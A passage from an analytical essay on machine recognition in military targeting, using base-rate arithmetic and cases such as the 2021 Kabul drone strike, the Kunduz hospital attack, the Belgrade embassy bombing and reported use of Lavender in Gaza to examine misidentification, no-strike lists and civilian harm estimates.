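Most people would guess a much higher figure for a model that is right at least nine times out of ten on either kind of vehicle. The result is low because the other vehicles outnumber the targets 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are targets. This is Bayes' theorem. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

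P(target, given a flag) = *d* × *b* / [*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)]

A flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a target by *d*/*f*, which here is 0.90/0.05, or 18. The odds start at 1 to 49 and become 18 to 49. If staff add an independent second check of the same quality and it also flags the vehicle, the odds are multiplied by 18 again, to 324 to 49, or a probability of about 87 percent. The second check removes all but about 25 of the 490 false alarms, but it also rejects 18 of the 180 real targets, so the two checks together miss 38 of the original 200.

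The base rate matters as much as the quality of the model. With the same error rates, the results are:

| Share of vehicles that are real targets | Chance that a flagged vehicle is a target | After a second, independent check |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |
| 2% | 27% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 24% |

The top row might describe a column of vehicles near a front line, and the bottom row a city. At 27 percent, a detection would fail even Corn's "more likely than not" test. Staff cannot tell which row applies unless they know the base rate, and in a city they will usually be able to estimate it only roughly.

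The figures in the last column also depend on the checks being independent. If both rely on the same image, a shadow that caused a false alarm in the first check is likely to cause one in the second. Suppose the second check passes 98 percent of the real targets that the first one flagged, but also 80 percent of the false alarms. The chance that a flagged vehicle is a target then rises only from 27 percent after the first check to 31 percent after the second. If the second check repeats the first, the chance stays at 27 percent.

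According to Wolf, a human reviewer can either look over some of the software's data and ask whether the result seems right, or test for a feature that the software did not use. The second check is more likely to be independent of the software. Wolf also thinks that measuring the false-positive rate should come first, because without it nobody can judge how much a further check would help.

### Kabul, August 2021

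People can misjudge a target's status without using recognition software. On 29 August 2021, three days after a bombing at Kabul airport, a U.S. drone fired a missile at a Toyota Corolla outside a family home in the city. The military at first said it had killed an Islamic State suicide bomber. Three weeks later General Frank McKenzie, the head of Central Command, acknowledged that the strike had killed as many as ten civilians, including up to seven children, PBS reported.

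The driver, Zamarai Ahmadi, worked for a California-based aid organisation. The Intercept (2021) reports that he had been under aerial surveillance for eight hours. Just Security reports that during that time he filled large containers with water, because the supply at his home was unreliable, and that the targeting cell mistook the containers for explosives. According to a New York Times analysis of Central Command's file on the strike, relayed by Common Dreams, analysts concluded from a package's size and how carefully people handled it that it held explosives, and they interpreted Ahmadi's route as an attempt to evade surveillance.

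A second explosion at first seemed to support the mistaken identification. According to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, officials took it as evidence of a bomb in the car, but later thought a propane or gas tank was the more likely cause.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law. Stars and Stripes (2021) quotes him as calling the strike "an honest mistake". He blamed communication failures and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for an existing belief, and did not list a software fault among the causes.

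The analysts correctly identified a car and a man loading containers, but they were wrong about what was in the containers, and so about the car's status. The loading was weak evidence anyway. Suppose nine in ten bombers would load heavy containers during the day, and so would six in ten ordinary drivers in a city with water shortages. Seeing a driver do this would multiply the odds of a bomb by only 1.5. Five independent observations of that strength would multiply the odds by less than eight, so a car that started with a one-in-a-thousand chance of carrying a bomb would still have a chance below 1 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how a bomb can remain unlikely despite a long list of suspicious details. The analysts' observations were also not independent, because they interpreted each one in light of the same threat report.

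### Barisha, October 2019

In Barisha, a village in north-western Syria, software appears to have drawn attention to a vehicle that human observers had missed. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike there during the U.S. raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most U.S. surveillance was trained on his compound. About 300 metres away, three men were driving home from work at an olive press. Maven detected their vehicle, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two of the men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third, a father of five named Barakat, lost his right arm.

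The U.S. military rejected Barakat's claim. After an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in Manson's book on the programme. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version of the same investigation, adds that the number of strikes Maven's algorithms assisted in Iraq and Syria is still classified.

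As far as anyone has reported, the model correctly detected a vehicle, and an engineer scoring it would have counted the detection as a success. But a model that finds vehicles flags a labourer's van as readily as a fighter's. Its detection rate and false-positive rate for lawful targets are therefore about the same, so a flag barely changes the odds that a vehicle is a lawful target. The commander learned from the detection that there was a vehicle near the raid, but almost nothing about who was in it.

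He may have had other evidence. A vehicle approaching troops during a raid is a reasonable concern, and there is no public record of what else he saw or how long he had to decide. If Shabibi's account is right, though, the men were in danger because the software worked. It alerted people to a van they probably would not have noticed otherwise, and they had only seconds or minutes to decide what it was.

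### Lavender

In Gaza, software called Lavender reportedly supplied more of the judgment about a person's status. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, which relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The article's factual basis is disputed, and Wolf uses it as an illustration without assuming that Israeli forces used the system as described.

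According to the article, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and then rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100. Anyone above a chosen threshold became a potential target. An operator then checked only that the person was male, on the reasoning that the groups had no known women operatives. Abraham's sources put the error rate at about 10 percent, based on a check of a few hundred names that staff did by hand. The sources also said they spent about 20 seconds on each target.

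The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It describes the software as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence, and says analysts examine each target independently. Wolf notes that Israel also cites the wider targeting process, in which staff verify targets as they would without such software.

The two sides disagree largely about whether there was an independent second check. If 1,000 of 10,000 names are wrong and 50 of those 1,000 are women, checking that each target is male raises the share of real members from 90 percent to about 90.5 percent. An independent review as good as the second check in the vehicle example would raise it to about 99 percent. Neither side has published data showing which figure is closer to the truth.

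The 10 percent figure seems to be the share of flagged people who were not members, whereas the 5 percent in the vehicle example was the share of non-targets that the model flagged. These two rates can differ greatly. Suppose that 30,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents belonged to the two groups and that Lavender found 27,000 of them. If 10 percent of its list was wrong, it also flagged 3,000 of the other 2.27 million people, or about one in 750.

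That would be a remarkably low rate for software that relies on habits such as changing phones or addresses, which displaced families share. Perhaps the system had much better evidence than the article describes, or perhaps the reviewers who checked the sample were too willing to agree with its output. A few hundred names are enough to estimate an error rate reasonably well, but only if the reviewers know who was a member. The rate also holds only for the threshold in use when they took the sample.

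The numbers also depend on a legal dispute over which members of an organised armed group are lawful targets. Schmitt and Schauss, like the U.S. government, hold that all of them are, apart from medical and religious personnel. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the Geneva Conventions, would include only members with a continuous combat function. Identifying a Hamas bookkeeper as a target could therefore be correct on the first view and an error on the second.

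Locating the person added another possible error. According to the +972 article, a second program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted operators when a listed man reached his home. Its error rate is unknown. If it were right about the location 95 percent of the time, and Lavender were right about 90 percent of the names, both the name and the location would be right in only about 86 percent of alerts.

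### Would machines do better by watching longer and without fear?

Thorne argues that machines can improve identification. Algorithms can watch video around the clock without losing focus, and they can reduce the mistakes people make when they believe they are in danger. He wants software to sense and recommend while a person decides.

His examples support him quite well. In 2015 the crew of a U.S. gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for a compound about 400 metres away. Iranian air-defence operators shot down a Ukrainian airliner that they had mistaken for a missile. Lucas Kunce, a former Marine, described how his team killed a civilian holding a shoe because they believed he was throwing a grenade. In these cases, people under real or imagined threat mistook a target's form or identity. A good model might well have told an airliner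 from a missile, or detected that the gunship was aiming at the wrong coordinates.

The argument for watching longer fits the Kabul strike poorly. Eight hours of surveillance gave the analysts more material for a theory they already held, and software that counted containers without tiring would have given them the same material. The software could have helped if it had also recorded how many other drivers in Kabul carried similar containers, which would have shown how ordinary the behaviour was. But someone would have had to decide in advance that the comparison was worth making. Said proposed a human version of this check, a "red team" whose job is to argue against the prevailing interpretation.

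According to KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, Said found that the footage showed evidence of a child about two minutes before the launch, which the strike cell did not see at the time. A model that detects people might have caught it, possibly in time to stop the strike, but would not have corrected the belief that the car held a bomb.

The argument about fear is only partly right. Software isn't afraid, but people choose its threshold and act on its output. Said listed the heightened threat after the airport bombing among the causes of the Kabul strike. A commander who fears another bomb has a reason to set the threshold low, since a missed bomber may seem worse than a false alarm. At Barisha, the software kept monitoring where tired or distracted people had not, as Thorne hopes, but a commander in the middle of a raid then had to interpret what it found.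 If the +972 account is accurate, Lavender applied its threshold without fear to everyone in Gaza, but officers at war had picked that threshold and supplied the examples it learned from.

Thorne's argument is therefore strongest where an object's appearance nearly establishes its military status. For a warship at sea or a tank on a front line, a well-tested model could provide most of what positive identification requires, and a second sensor of a different type could provide much of the rest. In a city, or against fighters without uniforms, a detection is a reason to look more closely, and a commander would need separate evidence of what the vehicle or person is doing before reasonably treating the identification as positive.

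## Do no-strike lists still protect when software proposes the targets?

A no-strike list can save a hospital even if everyone involved has mistaken it for a barracks, because staff only have to compare the target's location with the locations on the list. This makes the list a useful backstop for recognition software, which may propose targets faster than people can study them. But the list is also a set of records, and in the U.S. system it comes from the same database as many of the target files.

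### How a command builds the list

Anyone who knows of a protected place can report it. Under the 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the armed services and intelligence agencies must do so, and coalition partners and civilian departments such as the State Department should. Commands can also expect other interested parties to report sites by phone, fax and email. People without access to the Modernized Integrated Database, which holds both protected sites and targets, send the details to a coordinator. The office responsible for that type of site then approves the entry.

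A good report gives the site's name, function, coordinates and perimeter, and if possible how many people work there and when. The more sensitive of the two no-strike categories has ten groups, including prisons, plants that could release toxic chemicals, and facilities that support astronauts.

Staff produce the first draft of the no-strike list by searching the database with a core set of category codes. This set leaves out apartment blocks, hotels and markets unless the command adds them. A target can therefore pass the check against the list even if families live next door, and staff have to find those families when they estimate civilian harm.

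No-strike lists also cover some areas more thoroughly than others. If a target list already exists, analysts look for protected sites around those targets first. In urban areas, they start with the national capital, then regional capitals, then other cities in order of size. This order makes sense when staff are limited and people choose targets slowly, but software can nominate a building in a small town where nobody has yet looked for clinics.

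Each command has its own procedure for updates. Later reviews may cover only additions and deletions because the original entries are considered verified, so an entry that was once correct may go unexamined for years. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs state that the 90-day limit on images used to estimate damage is not a standard for how often to update the database. They let commands add an unverified site immediately if it is in danger and confirm the details later.

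### How a site comes off the list

When a protected site comes into military use, staff normally create a second database record with a "hostile" category code and keep the original. If the site shows no sign of returning to its original function within 12 months, the command should ask for the protected record to be removed. Analysts are supposed to keep reviewing the removed record. If they don't, and a school reopens in the building two years later, the database will still list the site only as a military target.

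Hospitals have an additional safeguard because the First Geneva Convention, which the Joint Chiefs quote, allows their protection to end only after a warning has gone unheeded. Claude Maon, the legal director of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), sets out the full conditions in *Attacks on the medical mission* (2026). The harmful acts must have continued after the warning, the misused part of the hospital must itself be a military objective, and the attack must satisfy the rules on proportionality and precautions.

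Maon also wants the warning to describe the alleged misuse and to go to the hospital's managers as well as the enemy, even if this reveals intelligence sources or loses the attacker the element of surprise. That is her view of good practice, and many commanders would probably resist it. A hostile code shows that someone has reclassified the hospital, but not whether anyone gave the required warning, so a program that selects targets by code cannot establish that an attack would be lawful.

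### Searching around an aimpoint

Palantir, which built the Maven Smart System, also makes the Collateral Concern Check, a program that compares proposed targets with the no-strike list. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes the program from a company demonstration. It searches a circle around a proposed target and reports any protected or civilian site listed in the data it searches. That data always includes the no-strike list, but the user decides what other data to include, how wide the circle is and how many times to repeat the check before the strike. Two headquarters using the same software could therefore get different results for the same building.

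David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghanistan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he welcomes such tools. But he does not expect them to be used in a war with China, where there could be tens of thousands of targets a day and the most important would be far from civilians. The number of targets is a weak objection to this particular check, because a computer can search around ten thousand points very quickly. People would need time to examine the hits, but there would be few of them if Deptula is right about where the targets are.

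The search can fail because of simple geometry. Suppose the database records a hospital as a single point. The program reports the hospital only if

*d* ≤ *r*

where *d* is the distance from the aimpoint (the exact spot the weapon should hit) to the recorded point, and *r* is the search radius. If the hospital compound measures 240 by 180 metres and the point is in the middle, each corner is √(120² + 90²) = 150 metres away. A search with a radius of 100 metres around a ward in one corner finds nothing, even though the aimpoint is inside the hospital. If the database holds the compound's outline, the distance from the aimpoint to the hospital is zero and the program finds it at any radius.

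Staff could compensate by searching a wider circle around each target, but doubling the radius quadruples the area. In a dense city, nearly every search would then return several entries from the no-strike list, and a tired officer could easily dismiss the one that mattered.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff require corner points for each facility in the database and encourage analysts to supply a full outline, partly because automated tools work better with one. However, a list that staff extract from the database has to include only one coordinate per site. Whether a search uses points or outlines therefore depends on what analysts recorded and what the command loaded.

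### Missing, outdated and misplaced entries

A search of the no-strike list won't find a site that isn't on it. A clinic that opened in a private house last month, for example, may be missing because nobody reported it or because the report is still awaiting approval.

Other sites have outdated entries, which are still a problem. *Clarification*, an Associated Press notice (Madhani, Frankel and colleagues, 2026), confirms that in March 2026, shortly after the strike on the school in Minab, a Pentagon office was discussing how to update out-of-date no-strike lists.

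An entry can also be current but give the wrong location. The Joint Chiefs warn that coordinates taken from some coarser imagery are not accurate enough for automated tools. If a hospital's recorded position is 300 metres off, the program may protect an empty lot and report nothing at the hospital. An error in the target's coordinates can have the same effect, because the program then searches around a place where the weapon will not land.

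The U.S. bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows how errors in the target file and the protected-site records can combine. The strike, on 7 May 1999 during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, killed three Chinese citizens and injured about 15 other people. A committee at the ICTY, the United Nations war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, reviewed the attack using mainly public statements.

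The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav agency that procured military supplies. An intelligence officer had its street address but no map that showed the building, so the officer estimated its position from two commercial maps and one U.S. government map, using land-navigation techniques that give only an approximate location. The estimated position was that of the embassy. None of the maps or the databases that staff used to verify targets accurately showed the embassy's current location.

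Several later reviews checked the coordinates on the target sheet and the information an analyst had entered in the database, but not how the officer had located the building. The ICTY committee called this a "circular process". Late in the process, another intelligence officer began to suspect the location was wrong, but the concern never reached the senior managers who might have stopped the strike.

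John Hamre, then deputy secretary of defense, gave Congress a similar account in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (Hamre, 1999). A few people in the U.S. government knew where the embassy was, but nobody consulted them. The officers who approved targets normally assumed that the location was right, and the target folder did not record how the analyst had found it. Hamre thought they would have objected if they had known. He suggested recording the method in the folder and setting a higher standard for office buildings in cities than for large, distinctive sites such as refineries. He also concluded that the no-strike system was sound in concept but inadequate in practice because its databases were out of date.

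Hamre pointed out that, of about 900 targets struck, this was the only one that staff had misidentified during target development. A single case is a poor basis for estimating an error rate, but at that rate, the more than 13,000 targets that U.S. forces hit in Iran in 2026 would include about 14 such mistakes. A process that seems very reliable in a small campaign could therefore still produce a wrong strike every few days in a large one.

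### Kunduz: a correct entry that nobody used

MSF's hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, was on the no-strike list at the right location, according to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. MSF had sent the coordinates to U.S. and NATO officials on 29 September 2015, and the U.S. headquarters in Kabul had passed them to its subordinate commands. On 3 October, a U.S. gunship attacked the hospital.

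General John Campbell, who led U.S. forces in Afghanistan, said the AC-130 gunship took off 69 minutes early to help troops under fire, without the usual briefing or the no-strike data (Campbell, 2015, *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*). Crews could normally receive such information in flight, but the aircraft's satellite link failed on the way (Garamone, 2016, *Centcom Commander*), so the crew arrived over Kunduz without the list.

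After an apparent missile attack, the crew moved to an orbit about eight miles away, where the aircraft's sensors were less accurate. A controller on the ground sent the correct coordinates of the intended target, a government compound that Afghan forces believed insurgents had occupied. The aircraft's system placed the coordinates in an open field. The crew looked nearby for a large building that fitted the description and settled on the hospital. When the aircraft came closer, its system pointed to the correct compound, but by then the crew trusted the description more than the coordinates.

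The Department of Defense training presentation *Lessons Learned Vignette* adds that the crew watched the hospital for more than an hour and saw people walking about, none apparently armed. The crew asked the controller to verify the target and received only an "affirmative". They didn't know that the controller could not see the building. The ground force did not know that MSF had a hospital in the city.

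One minute before firing, the crew radioed the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. According to Campbell, the headquarters had the no-strike list and MSF's coordinates, but nobody realised that the crew's coordinates matched. The staff had no video from the aircraft and believed that troops on the ground needed immediate protection. The crew fired for about 29 minutes and continued after MSF phoned Bagram to report the attack. U.S. investigators counted 30 dead, while MSF counted 42, including 14 of its staff (Doctors Without Borders, 2016).

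Checking the planned target against the list would probably not have saved the hospital. The ground controller's coordinates were right, and the compound they described was about 400 metres from the hospital, so a narrow search around it would have missed the hospital. Staff needed to check where the crew was aiming, and they had that information for one minute. A program could have found the match within seconds, although someone would still have had to believe the alert and reach the crew by radio. Campbell said that the failures contributing to the strike included the lack of a single system for vetting targets against the list. The strike is a good argument for automating the comparison, even for targets that people choose.

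After the investigation, CENTCOM (2016) reported that aircraft systems now carried the no-strike database before take-off, that staff had verified the coordinates of MSF's and similar facilities, and that Campbell had ordered his forces to apply the list. A preloaded list solves the problem of a broken radio link, but it is a copy, so it will not include a field hospital reported an hour after the aircraft leaves. It also does not help if the crew never compares the building in its sights with the list.

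### When the list and the target file share an error

Suppose that software and analysts propose 1,000 aimpoints, and that 20 of them lie on sites now in protected use, such as a barracks that has become a school. If the no-strike list covers 95 percent of these sites, it blocks 19 strikes and lets one through. If the list relies on the same outdated records as the target files and covers only half of the sites, it lets ten through.

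A no-strike list that is 95 percent complete could stop 95 percent of mistaken nominations of protected sites, or only half. Suppose a country has 10,000 protected sites, of which 9,500 are on the list and 500 are missing. If 20 protected sites were nominated by mistake, at random, about one would be missing from the list. But the mistakes may not be random. If a database still describes a school as a barracks, that record may both keep the school off the list and lead to its nomination. Ten of the 20 mistakes could then fall on the 500 missing sites, a rate of one in 50, and ten on the 9,500 listed sites, a rate of one in 950. An audit of the whole list would show that it was 95 percent complete, but not that it stopped only half of the mistaken nominations.

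No-strike lists protect much better against errors of recognition than against errors in the records. If an image-recognition model mistakes a hospital's generator for a radar, the hospital's database record is still correct, and the list will probably catch the error. But if the software searches records for barracks, it will find a school that is wrongly recorded as one, and a no-strike list drawn from the same database is likely to omit that school. This is a common-cause failure, meaning that one faulty input defeats several checks at once.

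Proposing more targets also increases the number of protected sites that a no-strike list misses. If a force proposes 5,000 aimpoints instead of 1,000 and the proportions stay the same, the better list misses five protected sites and the worse one misses 50. Faster nomination leaves less time to find the stale records before someone acts on them.

### What software could add to the list

Software can trace the outlines of buildings in satellite images, which would reduce the number of buildings missed when a no-strike list records a site as a single point. It is less useful for deciding which buildings belong to a hospital, so an analyst or the hospital has to identify them.

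Change detection compares new images with old ones and flags differences, such as a new wall or a playground where there used to be a parade ground. Commands could run it on each nominated target, rather than a whole country at once, and ask an analyst to review any site that had changed since the date of its record. But someone has to connect the results to the database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* quotes an unnamed source who said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes at the Minab site, but that the findings never reached the database. This is one person's account, though it fits a familiar problem with separate military data systems.

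Open maps, news reports and aid organisations' records could reveal sites that the military database lacks. Palantir's engineers also propose phone-location data and recent photos from social media. These sources are useful mainly because they are independent of the database. In the worked example, the list with shared errors missed ten protected sites. Raising its catch rate from 50 to 60 percent would reduce that to eight. Adding an independent map that showed 60 percent of the sites the list missed would reduce it to four. If the map also marked something civilian at 10 percent of the other 980 aimpoints, staff would have to examine 98 extra cases, which seems worthwhile.

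A command would use open data only as a reason to look again at a site, not as proof that the site was protected. This would limit the harm from relying on open data, even though much of it is unreliable and an enemy could add a fake clinic to a public map to shield a rocket launcher. The rule that lets commands list unverified sites already allows this kind of caution. The greater danger is that staff would learn to ignore the alerts if false entries were frequent. Some open sources may also copy each other or old government maps, and would then add less independent evidence than they appear to.

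### Recognising protective emblems

Hospitals and ambulances may display a red cross, red crescent or red crystal, and a model could learn to find these emblems in imagery. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, published in April 2026, argues that the Pentagon should require models to learn this. The Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise humanitarian workers, and no standard for testing whether they do. The article also says that emblems appear to be missing from military training data or treated as background, but this is an inference because the data are mostly secret.

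The Just Security article proposes pass/fail tests in which a model must not recommend a strike when a protective emblem is present. Before using a system in a region, commanders would also have to confirm that testers had validated it for the aid organisations and civilian conditions there. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would help set standards and assemble training images. These requests seem modest, since emblems are simple, standard shapes and should be easier to learn than the many forms of a rocket launcher. But the article gives no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how well a model would recognise a faded cross on a dusty roof.

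CENTCOM found that the Kunduz hospital had no internationally recognised emblem that the crew could readily see at night, so a model searching the same video for emblems would probably not have found one either. Many aid organisations use their own logos, which vary widely and do not have the same legal status as the red cross. Schools, homes and markets do not carry medical emblems. If a no-strike list missed ten sites, three of them clinics, and two of those clinics had a visible emblem, perfect emblem recognition would save two of the ten sites. Emblem recognition could even do harm if operators began to treat the absence of an emblem as evidence that a building was military.

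An enemy might also paint a red cross on an ammunition store. The law of war forbids this, and Just Security notes that such abuse would not permit indiscriminate attacks, but it does give commanders a reason to distrust a painted sign. *A next generation protective emblem* therefore proposes an emblem that machines could detect at several frequencies and authenticate. The paper considers machine learning to read the signal and encryption to prevent misuse. Such an emblem might have been detectable in the dark at Kunduz. However, hospitals would need the equipment and armed forces would need compatible sensors, and Just Security considers the technical hurdles to wide adoption high.

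The Red Cross's digital emblem is a way for computers to recognise protected medical and humanitarian assets in cyberspace, according to Digital Watch's *Law, Tech, Humanity, and Trust*. It has gained some support. ICRC's *IHL's lighthouse* (2026) records a pledge by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord and a new network to speed up its introduction. The emblem could help an attacker avoid disabling a hospital's computers, but the camera of a drone flying over the hospital would not detect it.

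## What does machine recognition change in estimates of civilian harm?

Recognition software can help staff estimate civilian harm by counting people near the target, outlining buildings and spotting recent changes. But the estimate assumes that the target is correctly identified in its file, and counting the people around it does not test that assumption.

### What each level asks

Under the 2015 method of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the analyst works up through five levels and normally stops at the first that gives a "low" result.

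| Level | Question | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | Could any conventional weapon in the inventory endanger civilians or civilian objects here? | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2. General analysis | Is the risk acceptable if the force uses only guided weapons? | Most guided weapons |
| 3. Weaponeering | Is there a warhead, fuze and delivery method that keeps civilian objects outside the danger area? | That combination |
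| 4. Refined analysis | Would the neighbouring buildings withstand the blast, given how they are built? | A specific warhead, usually set to explode inside the target or underground |
| 5. Casualty analysis | How many civilians would the strike probably harm? | An attack at the times of day when the estimate is within the limit |

Each level restricts the attacker further, which can make the mission more likely to fail or put the crew at more risk. Houston Cantwell, a retired general, described the same trade-off to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 2010 he was flying an F-16 over an Afghan town from which insurgents were firing on a U.S. convoy. He believed dropping his 500-pound bombs would be lawful but would also destroy nearby buildings, so he held back. He could wait because the insurgents' fire was not hurting the convoy. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions.

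Sites with both military and civilian uses (dual-use sites), chemical plants, and sites where the enemy is holding human shields need a casualty estimate whatever the earlier levels show. At a dual-use site, the analyst counts everyone inside as a civilian unless intelligence shows otherwise.

Only the fifth level can produce a final estimate of "high". The analyst calculates separate casualty figures for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The force may attack only at times when the figure is within the casualty cutoff. If every figure exceeds the cutoff, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated it. A strike with a low estimate can also go to a higher authority, for example because it might release toxic chemicals or have effects across a border.

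Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that the cutoff for civilian casualties, which the Pentagon dropped in 2018, had forced commanders to discuss how many were acceptable. The Pentagon says its estimation process is rigorous without one. Holewinski's point matters more as software speeds up the estimates, because a figure that appears in seconds won't prompt a discussion unless there is a limit to compare it with.

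### From floor space to casualties

In schematic form, the casualty estimate for each building is:

casualties = area affected × people per unit of area × share expected to be harmed

Suppose a strike would affect 200 square metres of a house. A table for the region gives two people per 100 square metres at night, and the analyst expects half of them to be harmed. The estimate is 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2 casualties, dead or wounded. The analyst repeats this for every affected building, adds any human shields known to be there, and rounds the total up to a whole number.

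If relatives have moved in and the house really holds ten people per 100 square metres, the same strike would harm ten. The formula multiplies its inputs, so a fivefold error in the number of occupants becomes a fivefold error in the estimate, however well engineers have modelled the blast.

The number of occupants is probably the weakest of the three inputs. Weapons tests give a reasonable basis for the other two, but the number of occupants comes from population tables, which describe how people normally use a type of building, such as a school or a restaurant. The Joint Chiefs let a ground commander's current information replace the table, and they warn against presenting the result as a precise casualty count.

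The method leaves out passers-by, secondary explosions and malfunctions. It also requires no estimate for guns of up to 105 millimetres that a crew fires directly at a target, since the danger comes mainly from where the rounds land. Gunships like the one that attacked the hospital in Kunduz carry such guns. Their crews can fire without an analyst first counting the people nearby, though they must still follow the law of war.

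### Mosul, March 2017

On 17 March 2017, an Iraqi air controller asked the U.S.-led coalition to strike a large two-storey building in the Jadidah district of Mosul, where two Islamic State snipers were firing on Iraqi troops. A coalition headquarters in Erbil approved the request, and an aircraft dropped one guided bomb, according to Air Force Times (2017). The strike was one of about 80 the coalition carried out in the city that day.

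The bombing killed both snipers, 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors and four in a neighbouring building, according to the coalition task force's own *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (CJTF-OIR, 2017). Another 36 people were unaccounted for. The investigators concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that Islamic State had placed in the building, and that these caused its collapse.

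The coalition had correctly identified the snipers in Mosul. The estimate failed because of unseen occupants and a secondary explosion, both of which the method handles badly. According to KPBS's *Pentagon Blames 'Secondary Explosion' In Strike That Killed Civilians In Mosul* (2017), officials learned only after the attack that civilians were inside, and the Pentagon's report said U.S. personnel "could not have predicted" them. Rights groups accused the coalition of taking too few precautions.

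The Pentagon's defence is more convincing for this one building than for the campaign. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a report from the research organisation CNA, warns against assuming that civilians will flee a conflict area, because confirmed incidents include families hiding in buildings amid heavy fighting. Suppose that one in 50 buildings in a besieged district shelters 100 people and the others are empty. A planner who can't tell which buildings are occupied should expect an average of two people in each, and at least one occupied building in most groups of 80. Estimating zero each time would usually be right for a single building, but would understate the expected number of occupants across the campaign.

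Recognition software would probably not have helped much in Mosul, because an overhead camera cannot see people on the lower floors of a building. The software might have counted people entering the building over several days, if a drone had watched it for that long and someone had kept the count.

### Adding the risk of a wrong target

U.S. procedure treats positive identification as a yes-or-no question. Once the analyst has confirmed that someone identified the target, any remaining chance of a mistake drops out of the estimate. Putting it back takes one line of arithmetic. If *c* is the expected number of civilian deaths when the identification is right, *m* the number when it is wrong, and *p* the probability that it is wrong, then:

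expected deaths = (1 − *p*) × *c* + *p* × *m*

Take a strike with an estimate of 0.5 civilian deaths, a 5 percent chance of misidentification, and ten deaths if the target turns out to be civilian:

0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.975

The corrected figure is almost double the original. Over 1,000 such strikes, the estimates would add up to 500 deaths, while the true expected total would be 975. About 500 of those deaths would come from the 50 strikes on wrong targets, and no one could identify those strikes from their estimates.

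| Chance of misidentification | Expected deaths per strike | Share from wrong targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.6 | 17% |
| 5% | 0.98 | 51% |
| 10% | 1.45 | 69% |
| 20% | 2.4 | 83% |

A strike that mistakes civilians for the target usually kills more of them than a strike on a real target nearby, because the attacker is aiming at them. The Kabul strike of 2021 killed as many as ten people around one car. A figure of ten deaths can therefore be plausible, though it may look high beside an estimate of 0.5.

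A good reason to keep identification as a separate test is that a commander who relied only on the corrected figure could accept a doubtful identification because the expected civilian toll was low. If a man alone in a field has a 40 percent chance of being a farmer, the expected civilian toll of killing him is 0.4, lower than in the example above, yet few lawyers would accept an attack on evidence that weak. The correction therefore makes sense only for targets that have already met the standard of reasonable certainty.

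Nobody knows *p* for a particular strike, which is another objection to including it. But leaving it out has the same effect as setting it to zero. A commander could calculate the result with *p* at 1, 5 and 10 percent and see whether the decision changes.

The correction also affects which software is worth having. Thorne expects AI to improve models of weapons effects, so that analysts can foresee harm they now miss. In the 5 percent example, halving the ordinary harm would cut expected deaths from 0.975 to about 0.74, and so would halving the misidentification rate. At 10 percent, better identification saves about twice as many lives as better blast modelling, while at 1 percent better blast modelling saves more. If software lets a force strike five times as many targets with the same error rate, the force will hit five times as many wrong ones, although the estimate for each strike would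 still be 0.5.

### How often the target is wrong

The evidence on misidentification varies considerably. U.S. forces in Afghanistan assumed that civilians usually died because they were near a valid target. Lewis and Ilachinski report that in about half the incidents, the people those forces attacked were themselves civilians. Measures based on the mistaken assumption failed to stop the number of incidents from rising between 2006 and 2008.

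The Pentagon's files from Iraq and Syria give a much lower figure. The journalist Azmat Khan obtained its confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties and visited nearly 100 of the sites. Her review, which The New York Times published in December 2021, found that the military cited misidentification in 4 percent of cases. At the sites the newspaper visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

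One of the cases was a U.S. strike in July 2016 near Tokhar, in northern Syria. Special operations forces believed they were bombing three Islamic State staging areas and reported killing 85 fighters. Khan found that they had hit houses where farming families were sheltering and killed more than 120 villagers. An estimator who accepted the description "staging area" would have had no reason to count the people inside as civilians.

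These percentages measure different things. The Afghan figure includes shootings at checkpoints, where a frightened soldier may mistake a driver for a bomber, while much of the Iraqi and Syrian campaign consisted of air strikes in cities. Khan could not visit a random sample of sites, but the military assessors often had only the footage and intelligence that had produced the original mistake, which could explain why they found so few misidentifications. The true share in the air campaign was probably well above 4 percent.

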